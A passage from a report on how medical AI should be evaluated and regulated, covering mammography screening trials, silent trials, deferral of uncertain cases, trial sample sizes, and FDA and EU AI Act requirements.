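When no radiologist reads an examination, a cancer that one would have seen can go undetected. The Spanish trial could detect such cancers because radiologists also read the same examinations in the standard way, and its 15.2% gain is net of any cancers that the AI strategy missed. A programme that stopped reading these examinations would lose that check and would learn of missed cancers only when interval cancers appeared.

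The other studies suggest that few cancers would be missed if nobody read the examinations AI rated as low-risk. In MASAI's first report, examinations with scores of 1 to 7 contained 6 of the 244 cancers found in the AI group, or 2.5%. Leaving them unread would have removed about two-thirds of the remaining readings. In PRAIM, radiologists found 20 of the AI group's 1,679 cancers in examinations tagged normal. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged examinations, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15% lower. The trade-off looked worse for an earlier AI studied in *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, where skipping examinations with scores of 5 or less saved 47% of the work but missed 7% of the cancers that radiologists had found.

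These figures leave out the cancers that radiologists also missed. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* covers 949 cancers that Norwegian radiologists found at screening and 305 interval cancers. The AI scored only 3% of the cancers found at screening between 1 and 7, but 36% of the interval cancers. A low score is therefore good evidence that radiologists would find nothing, but weaker evidence that the woman has no cancer. Radiologists had already read the examinations of the women with low scores and interval cancers, so leaving those examinations unread would not have caused the interval cancers, though the AI would not have prevented them either.

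PRAIM also contains a hint that a "normal" tag can change how carefully a radiologist looks. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on an examination tagged normal and 30 seconds on one with no prediction. They found one cancer for every 7,700 examinations tagged normal in the AI group, and one for every 4,300 in the group read without the AI's support. These rates rest on only 20 and 25 cancers, and the groups weren't random, so the gap could be due to chance or a difference between readers. If the effect is real, radiologists who read examinations quickly because the AI tagged them normal already miss some of the cancers that would be missed if nobody read them.

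Radiologists also do things during a reading that an AI score doesn't cover. In MASAI's first report, 114 of the 440 recalls among women with scores of 1 to 9 were for symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump. A programme that leaves examinations unread by radiologists needs another way to act on such symptoms. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* quotes the Spanish researchers as calling for automated image quality checks and continuous monitoring of the AI before anyone adopts their approach, since no radiologist would be there to notice a blurred image.

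### When the radiologist is the one in doubt

A programme could also act on the radiologist's uncertainty instead of the AI's. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* (Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Tehran with four radiologists who had two to five years' experience of mammography. Each read 300 stored cases, 60 of them with cancer, and could mark a case as uncertain. They then saw the AI's assessment and could change their answer. The researchers also calculated what would have happened if the AI had decided every uncertain case.

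| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 54.8% | 83.6% |
| Radiologists free to revise after seeing the AI's assessment | 59.0% | 82.4% |
| AI decides the uncertain cases | 70.5% | 91.1% |
| AI alone | 80.6% | 75.4% |

Letting the AI decide the uncertain cases worked better than leaving the choice to the radiologists, who, much like the German dermatologists described earlier, made little use of its advice. The size of the gain depends on how uncertain answers are counted. Under the study's other counting method, the radiologists alone had a sensitivity of 67.3% and a specificity of 87.3%, and the improvement in sensitivity could be due to chance.

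The result does not easily apply to screening. One in five of the test cases had cancer, compared with about six in 1,000 women at screening, and all four readers were junior. On its own, this AI would have recalled about a quarter of the healthy women, so a screening programme would have to be confident that it did much better on the cases radiologists find difficult. The rule would also let the AI decide the hardest cases, which reverses the safeguard in PRAIM, where a radiologist made the final decision on every alert.

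## What evidence should exist before such a system is used on patients?

The MASAI trial gave clearer evidence than PRAIM because it assigned women at random, but it needed more than 100,000 of them. Few hospitals can run a trial that large for every product, so most of the evidence has to come from cheaper tests that rule out bad systems early. The stages below begin after a model has done well on held-out data.

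| Stage | Question | What to measure about uncertainty | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation at outside hospitals | Does the model work on patients unlike those it learned from? | Calibration and the error rate at each answer rate, by hospital and patient group | Errors don't fall as the model answers fewer cases, or its net benefit is no better than treating everyone or no one |
| Silent trial with local recalibration | Does it work here, on live data? | Calibration, the daily answer rate, and physicians' usual accuracy on the cases it would defer, all by patient group | Calibration is still poor after recalibration, or the model would defer more cases than staff can review |
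| Test with clinicians | Do physicians decide better with this display and protocol? | Accuracy on deferred cases and time to review them | Physicians do worse on deferred cases than they do without AI |
| Small supervised launch | Can a ward carry out the protocol safely? | Answer rate, time from deferral to review, missed deadlines and overrides, by patient group | Reviews come too late, or the output contributes to serious harm |
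| Controlled trial of the whole protocol | Do patients do better? | All of the above, with outcomes for answered and deferred patients together | Patients do worse, or do no better at a higher cost |

A hospital should set its limits before it sees any results. It will have to choose most of them itself because many of these measures have no accepted threshold, as Kelly points out in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*. Kelly suggests treating a statistically significant rise in calibration error from its level at approval as a breach that obliges the hospital to act.

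### Outside hospitals

*Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy*, an appraisal of models that predict antibiotic resistance, cites one whose AUROC fell from above 0.93 to about 0.77 on outside data. It advises treating any published AUROC as an upper limit. It also says that a hospital can use an uncalibrated model at a fixed cut-off if someone has measured sensitivity and specificity at that cut-off on outside patients. But physicians can't treat a 30% output from such a model as a 30% risk. So the evidence a hospital needs depends on whether physicians will see a probability or only a flag.

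Developers can test abstention at this stage without involving any physician's decisions. *Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) recommends plotting errors against the share of cases the model answers, removing inputs to see how the system responds, and choosing the operating point with clinicians. In the invented example from the section on deferral, the model's error rate fell from 11.5% to 4.3% when it answered only 70% of scans. If the error rate at an outside hospital stayed near 11% no matter how many cases the model declined, its confidence score would be useless there, even if its overall accuracy were good.

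### A silent trial that found a broken model

Researchers in Toronto built a model to read ultrasound images of children with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor urine drainage. It predicts which kidneys are obstructed and will need surgery. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports the model's performance in silent trials that began in August 2020. The first covered 523 kidney examinations in 150 patients, and the second covered 711 in 202.

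| Test | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, after correcting the image format | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent trial, after retraining | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

In the first silent trial, the model flagged every kidney as obstructed. The team noticed that the new patients were younger and that a different share had the problem on the right side, but adding age and side to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was that the training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When the researchers converted the new images to JPEG, the AUROC rose to 0.85. A test on held-out data could not have revealed this fault, because the held-out images were in the same format as the training images.

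The third row of the table shows why a hospital also needs to recalibrate. The AUROC had nearly recovered, but the cut-off chosen to give 90% sensitivity now gave 98%, and specificity was less than half its original level. A hospital using that cut-off would have wrongly flagged two-thirds of the healthy kidneys. Kwong and colleagues added the first silent trial's data to the training set and tested the new model on new patients. When a model ranks patients well and only its probabilities are off, adjusting the probabilities or the cut-off on local data may be enough.

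The team also reports that sensitivity was above 90% in every patient group. They write that specificity was above 50% in every group, although their figure for left-sided swelling is 48%. Sensitivity was 100% in girls, but only six of the girls' examinations showed an obstructed kidney, and a model that catches 75% of such cases would find all six nearly one time in five. The team did not measure calibration, so the trial tested the data feed and the cut-off but not the accuracy of the predicted probabilities.

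Most silent trials find smaller problems. In *DEPLOYR*, 12 models that predict laboratory results generally had AUROCs several percentage points lower in a silent trial than on past records, partly because some data that seemed to be available in the records were not available when the predictions were made. In *From prediction to practice*, a model predicting which patients would miss an MRI appointment ran silently for 13 months on 5,882 appointments, and its AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.61. Its most useful input was the recorded reason for the appointment, and the share of appointments with no reason given had fallen from about 14% in 2015–2019 to 5–6% by the time the hospital began acting on the predictions.

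### Recalibrating without fooling oneself

A system can be poorly calibrated even when its AUROC is stable. *Validation is not enough*, a study of AI systems in clinical use, found that early in deployment two of them had an AUROC close to the original, but their risk estimates had already drifted. Such drift changes how many patients cross a treatment threshold, and so how many alerts staff receive.

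A hospital can recalibrate the model by splitting the silent trial into two periods. Suppose in the first period the model gives 500 patients a risk of about 20%, and 150 of them (30%) turn out to have the disease. The hospital can then adjust the model to report 30% for such patients. It should check the adjustment on patients from the second period, because an adjustment will look accurate on the patients it was fitted to. It should also set the cut-off for abstaining on the first period and check it on the second, since changing the probabilities changes how often the model answers.

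*A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* notes that the length of a silent trial depends on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the model predicts. Suppose a hospital wants 100 patients with the outcome for a rough check of calibration. If it sees ten urinary infections a day and 15% are resistant to the usual antibiotic, this will take about 67 days, plus two days for the last culture results. An outcome that affects 1% of the same patients would take about 1,000 days. Getting enough cases in each patient group would also take longer, which is a good reason for hospitals to pool their silent trials.

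A silent trial can also give a baseline for physicians' accuracy on the cases the model would have deferred, because physicians treat these patients without knowing that the model was unsure. If they are less accurate than the model on those cases, deferring them would make care worse.

There are no formal guidelines for silent trials, according to *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*. An international group called CANAIRI is writing some. The group made the case for local testing in McCradden, London and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025). Its leader, Melissa McCradden, would like silent trials to become mandatory, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

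### Testing clinicians with the real display

The next test should use the actual screen, wording and protocol. Its cases should include correct predictions, wrong predictions and deferrals in the proportions seen in the silent trial. The Michigan experiment on deferral is a good example to follow, except that its researchers used the correct answers to choose which predictions to withhold. A hospital should instead use the deferrals its own model produces.

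The ALLIANCE trial, reported in September 2026, shows why the hospital should measure accuracy and time together. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes the trial, which tested Prof. Valmed, a language model for physicians whose European CE mark allows it to be sold for medical use. Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues, who reported the trial in a medRxiv preprint, randomly assigned 82 physicians in Germany and Norway to diagnose three written cases of rare rheumatic disease with or without the software. According to Syfrah, the control group could use any resource except a language model.

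*AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (Yesil Science, 2026) compares physicians using diagnostic software with physicians using ordinary reference tools. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 33.3% of cases with the software and 35.0% without it. Before consulting anything, one group had been right in about 22% of cases and the other in about 23%, so ordinary reference tools helped about as much as the software did. The software alone was also right in 33.3% of cases. Physicians using it took 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 for the others, and were 57% confident on average, far above their accuracy.

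If the trial had measured only time, the software would have looked like a clear success because it halved the time per case. That may still be worthwhile if accuracy is unchanged, but each group made only about 120 diagnoses, so the trial could have missed a 10-point change in accuracy in either direction. Only about a quarter of the physicians were rheumatologists, and none examined a real patient. The researchers also found signs of over-reliance on the software. Faster review of deferred cases could hide this problem in the same way.

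### A small supervised launch

Once physicians do well on test cases, the hospital can try the system on one ward for a few weeks. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of AI in women's health, recommends checking during such a trial whether alerts reach the right person, how long they take, what happens when the system fails and why clinicians override it. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* adds that a person should approve each action and that the fallback should already have been tested. For the sample antibiotic protocol, a pharmacist could check each drug choice before the first dose, and staff could switch the model off one afternoon to see whether the ward returns smoothly to its usual guideline.

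A launch of this size is useful for finding late reviews and broken alerts, but it can't show whether patients benefit. A ward with ten eligible patients a day would treat 280 in four weeks, and a 10% deferral rate would produce only 28 deferred cases. If physicians chose the right drug in 22 of them, their true accuracy on deferred cases could be anywhere from about 60% to 90%. The launch should also last long enough for the novelty to wear off, since doctors' use of SHAKED more than halved within four weeks.

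### What the trial should compare

A controlled trial usually compares the AI with ordinary care. If the system reports uncertainty, the trial should include a third group that gets the same AI without its uncertainty output. Otherwise the hospital can't tell whether abstaining helped, a question the COMPOSER study left open. The hospital also needs to know whether the uncertainty output is useful enough to justify the time reviewers spend on it.

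No trial on patients seems to have compared the same AI with and without deferrals. Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, reviewed 54 randomised trials. The control groups got no intervention or a place on a waiting list in 12, standard care in 30, and a service delivered by people in the other 12. The Michigan experiment did make this comparison, but on written cases. The registered SCOUT trial, described earlier, comes close, but it mainly tests whether physicians save time.

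### Whom to randomise

| What the researchers randomise | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Needs the fewest patients | The same physician may treat both groups |
| Clinicians | Each clinician works in one way | Colleagues on a shared ward influence each other |
| Hospitals or wards | Tests the whole protocol, including who reviews cases | Needs many sites |
| The date on which each site starts | Every site eventually gets the system | Other changes over time can look like an effect |

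Randomising patients leads to contamination, in which the control group receives part of the intervention. A physician who has learned from sepsis alerts to measure lactate early will probably do so for control patients too, which makes the AI look less useful than it is. Contamination can also exaggerate the benefit, if physicians rely on the alerts and become less watchful with patients who have none.

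The problem is worse when the trial compares two versions of the AI, because a physician who sometimes sees "the model is unsure" may take its absence as a sign of confidence, even for patients in the group where the message never appears. For this comparison, it is therefore better to randomise clinicians, as the Michigan team did, or whole wards if reviewers are shared.

In a staggered launch, or stepped-wedge trial, every site starts with ordinary care and switches to the new system on a randomly chosen date. Suppose eight hospitals are testing a sepsis alarm, and two switch to it at the end of each quarter of the first year. From the fourth month to the twelfth, researchers can compare hospitals that have switched with those that haven't. If sepsis deaths fall everywhere in summer, they fall in both groups, so researchers won't mistake the seasonal drop for an effect of the alarm. The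 Saudi trial of a sepsis alarm used this design.

### Two sample sizes

Suppose a model clears 3,000 cases as normal without a physician's review, and later follow-up finds no missed disease in any of them. The true miss rate could still be above zero. If it were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no misses in 3,000 cases would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. The 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate is therefore about 1 in 1,000. When no misses are found, this limit is about 3 divided by the number of cases. A single miss in the 3,000 cases would raise it to about 1 in 630.

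Whether a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 is good enough depends on the disease. If only 1 in 1,000 patients had it, a rule that cleared everyone would have a miss rate of 1 in 1,000. In the first MASAI report, radiologists found one cancer for every 5,100 examinations with the lowest AI scores. A study would need 15,000 cleared cases with no misses to show that a miss rate is below 1 in 5,000. A study also shows much less about small groups of patients. If 150 of 3,000 cleared cases came from one ethnic group and none of those 150 was a miss, the study would show only that the miss rate in that group is probably below 2%.

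The second calculation is for a trial that measures deaths. The COMPOSER study forecast a mortality of 11.4% without the alarm and observed 9.5% with it. To find how many patients a randomised trial would need to detect such a fall, researchers can use a standard formula:

Patients per group = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two mortality rates. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to a 5% total chance of a false positive in either direction and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

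1. With p₁ = 0.114, p₁(1 − p₁) is 0.101.
2. With p₂ = 0.095, p₂(1 − p₂) is 0.086. The two add up to 0.187.
3. The difference between the rates is 0.019, and its square is 0.000361.
4. 7.84 × 0.187 ÷ 0.000361 is about 4,060 patients in each group.

That makes 8,120 patients with sepsis. San Diego's two departments recorded about 7.9 a day after the launch, so reaching that total would take them nearly three years. If the true fall were only 0.8 points, from 10.3% before launch to 9.5%, each group would need almost 22,000 patients.

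The calculation assumes that patients are independent and that there is no contamination. If control patients received a third of the benefit, the difference would shrink from 1.9 points to about 1.3, and the trial would need about 8,900 patients per group. Randomising hospitals avoids most contamination, but patients in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes, so each one adds less information. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of patients per hospital and ICC (the intraclass correlation) measures how alike their outcomes are. With 200 patients per hospital and an ICC of 0.01, the multiplier is 2.99, so the trial needs about 12,100 patients per group, or 61 hospitals in each.

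Comparing mortality when the AI is used with and without its uncertainty output would be harder still. If abstaining reduced deaths from 10.0% to 9.5%, a trial would need about 55,000 patients per group to detect the difference. Treatment decisions are a more practical measure. In the Michigan experiment, withholding the selected predictions raised the share of correct treatment decisions from 50% to 55%. A trial could detect that difference with about 1,560 decisions per group, though it would need more if each clinician made several decisions.

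### How many randomised trials exist, and what they found

The number of trials depends on which studies are counted. Rokach (2026), in *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, used language models to search the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov and found 8,532 studies involving AI by the end of April 2026. About 2,600 of these (30.5%) were randomised, though many had not finished. Another 21% were silent evaluations, and 38% were still testing models on past data. The median study had 193 participants, far fewer than a trial measuring deaths would need by the calculations above.

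Reviews of published results are much smaller:

| Review | Randomised trials | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Ceccarelli and colleagues, October 2026, all fields | 54 | 40 positive, 9 neutral, 4 mixed, 1 negative |
| Ong and colleagues, August 2026, heart and circulation | 31 | 22 positive, 9 with no significant effect |
| *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care*, 2025 | 19 | 11 positive |

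Ceccarelli and colleagues left out trials with simulated patients, such as ALLIANCE. About three-quarters of the trials they included had a positive result, but this doesn't mean that three-quarters of AI systems improve patients' health. In Ong, Ang and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (2026), most of the positive trials measured a step in care, such as how quickly a clinician got an image, and only seven of the 31 had a low risk of bias. The strongest result for patients came from decision support based on heart images, which reduced major events such as heart attacks by about 26% (plausible range 4% to 42%). Ong and colleagues rated the certainty of evidence as low or very low for every outcome they pooled.

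More than 90% of the patients in that review came from one British trial, which gave clinicians AI stethoscopes and covered 1.55 million people. New diagnoses of heart failure did not increase. The rate was 0.94 times the control group's, with a range of 0.86 to 1.02.

The evidence is weakest for language models. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) found 4,609 studies of them in clinical medicine, published from January 2022 to September 2025. Only 19 were prospective randomised trials, and most of the rest used simulated cases or exam questions. Few medical AI products on the market have been tested in a randomised trial either. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites an analysis of the 1,016 AI device authorisations the FDA had granted by December 2024. Among devices with any clinical study, 2.4% had data from a randomised trial.

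### What researchers are asked to report

Four sets of guidelines cover these stages. TRIPOD+AI applies to studies that develop or validate prediction models, DECIDE-AI to early use with clinicians, SPIRIT-AI to the protocols of randomised trials, and CONSORT-AI to their results. None has a separate item for cases that a model declines to answer, but several items are relevant.

Under TRIPOD+AI, researchers should report calibration as well as discrimination, confidence intervals, results in key patient groups, and how they chose any cut-off. They should also explain how users should handle poor or missing inputs. Under DECIDE-AI, they should report how often users agreed with the system, why users departed from it, which errors occurred, and how easy the system was to use. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends that studies of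 this kind also examine abstention.

SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI call for a description of the software version, how it fits into clinical work, how unusable inputs are handled, what form the output takes and how it contributes to decisions. CONSORT-AI also calls for an analysis of performance errors. A team could meet all these requirements and still leave out how many patients got no answer from the AI, what happened to them and how long they waited. Trial reports should give this information for each group of patients. They should also count patients without an answer in their assigned group, because excluding them would make the AI look better for declining hard cases.

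Many trials don't report even the existing CONSORT-AI items. In *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care*, the median trial reported nine of the 14 AI-specific items. An earlier review of 41 trials, summarised in Harvard AIM's *AI in randomized clinical trials*, found that none reported them all.

### Does every tool need a randomised trial?

The argument for requiring a randomised trial is that simpler tests can mislead. A model's AUROC can rise while its use causes deaths, as the radiotherapy example showed, and a before-and-after study can't separate the effect of an alarm from the effects of the season or the training that came with it. Staff praised the sepsis alarm in children's emergency departments, and only comparison with a control group showed that it did not speed up treatment. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* concludes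 that observational data cannot definitively establish clinical utility. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* says that AI clearly changes what clinicians do but that there is much less evidence that it improves patient outcomes, and it calls for multicentre trials large enough to measure deaths.

Opponents of a general requirement for trials point out that AI software changes quickly. A drug stays the same during a trial, but developers retrain and update software, so trials of AI often test what Rokach calls "moving targets". The vendor of a sepsis alarm might replace the model during a three-year trial. Epic's second sepsis model differs at each hospital that trains it on its own patients, so it's unclear what a single trial would test. Trials are also expensive, and *AI as an intervention* proposes using silent trials and past data to choose which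 systems should have one.

Randomisation also doesn't help if a trial measures the wrong outcome. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives the example of a trial showing that AI summaries save doctors time on paperwork, which doesn't establish whether the summaries leave out something important. It adds that a successful trial supports only the combination of model, clinicians and workflow that the researchers tested. A hospital that buys the software but doesn't follow the trial's protocol, or lacks the staff to review deferred cases, can't rely on the result.

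That last point weakens the objection about updates. If the trial tests a protocol with stated limits on calibration, answer rate and time to review, a hospital can run each new version silently and check that it stays within them. If it does, the trial's result probably still applies. If the new version defers twice as many patients, or different ones, the hospital needs at least new evidence from clinicians. This approach assumes that physicians respond to the new version as they did to the old one, so a change in the wording or display would also call for a new test.

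The evidence needed also depends on the tool's risk. A system that leaves examinations unread, or withholds treatment for a disease that can kill within hours, should have a randomised trial, because its mistakes may go unnoticed until patients are harmed. For a tool that only reorders scans that radiologists will read the same day, the first four stages and continued monitoring are probably enough.

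*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* recommends randomising where feasible and accepts that hospitals will often have to use other methods of comparison. Randomising is feasible more often than hospitals may think. A group of ten hospitals will rarely introduce a system at every site in the same week, and drawing lots for the order would take almost no extra effort.

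## What do regulators require?

In the United States, a company can sell most diagnostic AI after testing it only on stored data, and it can sell some decision-support software without showing the regulator any evidence. European rules go further and place duties on hospitals as well as manufacturers, but the AI-specific rules don't apply to medical devices until August 2028. Neither system requires all five stages of evidence described in the previous section.

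### Which software the FDA regulates

American law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating disease. In 2016 Congress made an exception for some decision-support software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January 2026, explains how the agency interprets the exception. Software escapes the device rules only if it meets four conditions:

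1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as heart tracings and continuous glucose readings.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, without relying mainly on the software.

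Under the first condition, any AI that reads mammograms or CT scans is a device. Under the fourth, so is software for urgent decisions, because the user has no time to check its reasoning. The FDA's examples of devices include software that detects sepsis and alerts staff.

Small differences in use can change whether the FDA enforces its device rules. A program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease from blood pressure, weight, smoking and a blood test gives one specific output, so it would normally fail the third condition. But the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. If the same program predicted a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours, the FDA would regulate it.

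The FDA takes the same lenient view of software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics. The model in the sample antibiotic protocol uses similar information, but the patient needs a first dose within 60 minutes, so the agency might consider the decision urgent and the model a device.

This is looser than the 2022 version of the guidance, which counted a risk score for a specific disease as a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, thought the 2022 version imposed conditions that were not in the law. The FDA replaced it on 6 January 2026 and made a small correction to the new version later that month. On 7 January it also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation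 of software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026).

Makers of exempt software still have a reason to disclose uncertainty. The FDA recommends that they meet the fourth condition by showing the physician any missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs for the patient, and by describing groups in which the software is untested or performs unevenly. In one FDA example, software suggests follow-up for lung patients based on their daily steps and points out days with missing data. In another, software trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The FDA counts it as a device because physicians can't see which inputs it used or what influenced its recommendation.

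These are recommendations, and a maker that decides its product is exempt doesn't need the FDA's agreement before selling it. A hospital buying exempt software therefore can't assume that anyone outside the company has checked its accuracy.

### What clearance usually rests on

Most AI devices reach the American market through 510(k) clearance. The maker must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, meaning that it has the same intended use and that any technical differences raise no new questions about safety or effectiveness. For a program that finds bleeding on brain scans, a comparison on stored scans may be enough. New types of low- or moderate-risk device can use the De Novo route. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval, which usually requires clinical studies.

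Equivalence to an earlier product is a weak test of benefit. If the earlier product was never tested on patients, a new product can match it without being shown to help them.

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) examined public information on 903 AI devices authorised by August 2024. It found a clinical performance study for 505 devices, and for 218 the documents stated that there was none. Only 41 of the 505 (8%) had a prospective study, which follows patients forward in time instead of using past records.

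*Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) classed 148 of 521 devices, or 28%, as prospectively validated, a higher share than in the later count. The two studies covered different sets of devices and classified evidence differently, so the gap doesn't show that testing got worse. In both, the researchers found no prospective test for most devices. A prospective study may also measure only accuracy, so even the devices that had one may lack evidence that patients did better.

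### What makers should tell users about uncertainty

In draft guidance on AI-enabled devices from January 2025, the FDA recommends that a device's label include:

- performance figures with confidence intervals, including results for different patient groups, hospitals and types of equipment;
- the results at each cut-off that users can choose, and how they can tell which one is active;
- what happens if a missing input stops the device from giving an output;
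- known limitations, such as having few training patients with a rare form of the disease;
- the meaning of any extra figure or picture that gives context to the output, which would include a confidence score or a heatmap.

Makers should also describe the statistical confidence of predictions, and other measures of uncertainty where they apply, in the public summary of their application.

Most of this describes the device's average performance. A confidence interval around its sensitivity shows how precisely the maker measured it, but not how uncertain the device is about an individual patient. The FDA's examples of performance measures for the label include the AUROC, sensitivity, specificity and predictive values, but not calibration or the answer rate. A physician could therefore have every listed measure and still not know whether about 20% of patients given a 20% risk have or develop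 the condition.

Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* notes that the draft also refers to repeatability and reproducibility studies as a way to quantify uncertainty in a device's output. These studies show whether the device gives the same answer when someone repeats a measurement or uses another machine. They wouldn't reveal a gap in the training data, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

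The FDA's draft most closely matches the first stage of evidence, validation at outside hospitals. The FDA says test data should generally come from different sites than the development data, and that at least three geographically diverse American sites may be appropriate. It also warns that telling users about a serious risk, such as poor performance in some patients, may not be enough to control that risk.

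The FDA has not yet finalised the draft, but doing so is one of its top priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027, as Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

### Agreeing future changes in advance

A maker must normally file a new FDA submission before significantly changing a device, which is awkward for software that needs regular retraining. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get specified changes authorized in advance. The FDA issued its current final guidance on these plans on 18 August 2025, according to National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025).

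A predetermined change control plan has three parts: a description of the intended changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the maker can release any change that follows the plan without asking the FDA again.

For example, the maker of a sepsis alarm might plan to retrain it every year on recent patients. The plan could require each new version to keep its AUROC, calibration and share of indeterminate results within set limits on new patients from three hospitals. If a new version returned "indeterminate" twice as often as before, the maker could not release it under the plan. A version that ordered antibiotics automatically would have a new purpose and need a new submission.

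Such a plan partly answers the objection that AI changes too quickly for lengthy trials. However, its protection depends on the limits the maker proposes and the FDA accepts. A plan that set limits only for AUROC, for example, would not prevent calibration from getting worse.

### Generative AI

The FDA has not yet decided how to regulate devices based on generative AI, such as language models. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper asking for views on how to assess the devices' risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* describes the proposal as a competency-based approach.

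The FDA's paper on generative AI medical devices sorts them by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports this approach but asks the FDA to refine it. Under this approach, a model that passes doubtful cases to a physician would act less independently than one that always answers. But if physicians rarely review those cases properly, the model would be no less independent in practice. According to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026), the FDA received hundreds of comments and plans to draft guidance by September 2027.

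### The European Union

Two sets of EU rules apply to medical AI. The Medical Device Regulation already covers software for diagnosis or treatment. Software that informs diagnostic or treatment decisions is at least class IIa, the second-lowest of four risk classes. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious harm, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. From class IIa upwards, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the maker's evidence before the device can carry the CE mark.

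The maker must also carry out a clinical evaluation, which can draw on published studies, past data and new studies. The regulation normally requires a clinical investigation on patients only for class III and implantable devices, with exceptions. The investigation need not be randomised. After launch, the maker must keep collecting data on safety and performance.

The AI Act adds a second set of duties for "high-risk" systems. These include AI medical devices that need assessment by a notified body, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. Manufacturers had asked to meet the AI requirements through the device rules alone. Negotiators of the 2026 amendment exempted some industrial AI but not medical devices, according to MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026).

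Three of the Act's duties bear directly on uncertainty:

- **Accuracy.** Makers must test the system against measures and limits they set beforehand, and state its level of accuracy in the instructions for use.
- **Instructions for use.** These must describe known risks, performance for particular groups where appropriate, and how to interpret the output.
- **Human oversight.** Makers must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard, override or stop it.

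The Act also requires hospitals to follow the instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary training, competence and authority. These duties cover more of daily use than the FDA's guidance does. But the Act doesn't prescribe calibration or any other measure of uncertainty, and it sets no time limit for reviewing a deferred case.

#### Which date applies to medical devices

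The EU AI Act's high-risk duties for medical devices apply from 2 August 2028. The EU postponed them from 2 August 2027 through Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the amendment sets a date of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law, including medical devices. The list of stand-alone systems also includes emergency patient triage, so a maker of triage software should check whether the earlier date applies.

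Systems already on the market before the deadline are generally exempt from the new duties until their makers significantly change the design. So a hospital could still be using an older sepsis alarm under the device rules alone well after August 2028. Under the Act's own version of the change plan, if the maker of a system that keeps learning specifies changes at the first assessment, those changes don't trigger a new assessment.

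The table compares both systems with the five stages of evidence.

| Stage | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Validation at outside hospitals | Recommended in draft guidance | Can form part of the clinical evaluation |
| Silent trial and local recalibration | No general requirement | No general requirement |
| Test with clinicians | Expected for some devices | Usability testing, plus design for human oversight from August 2028 |
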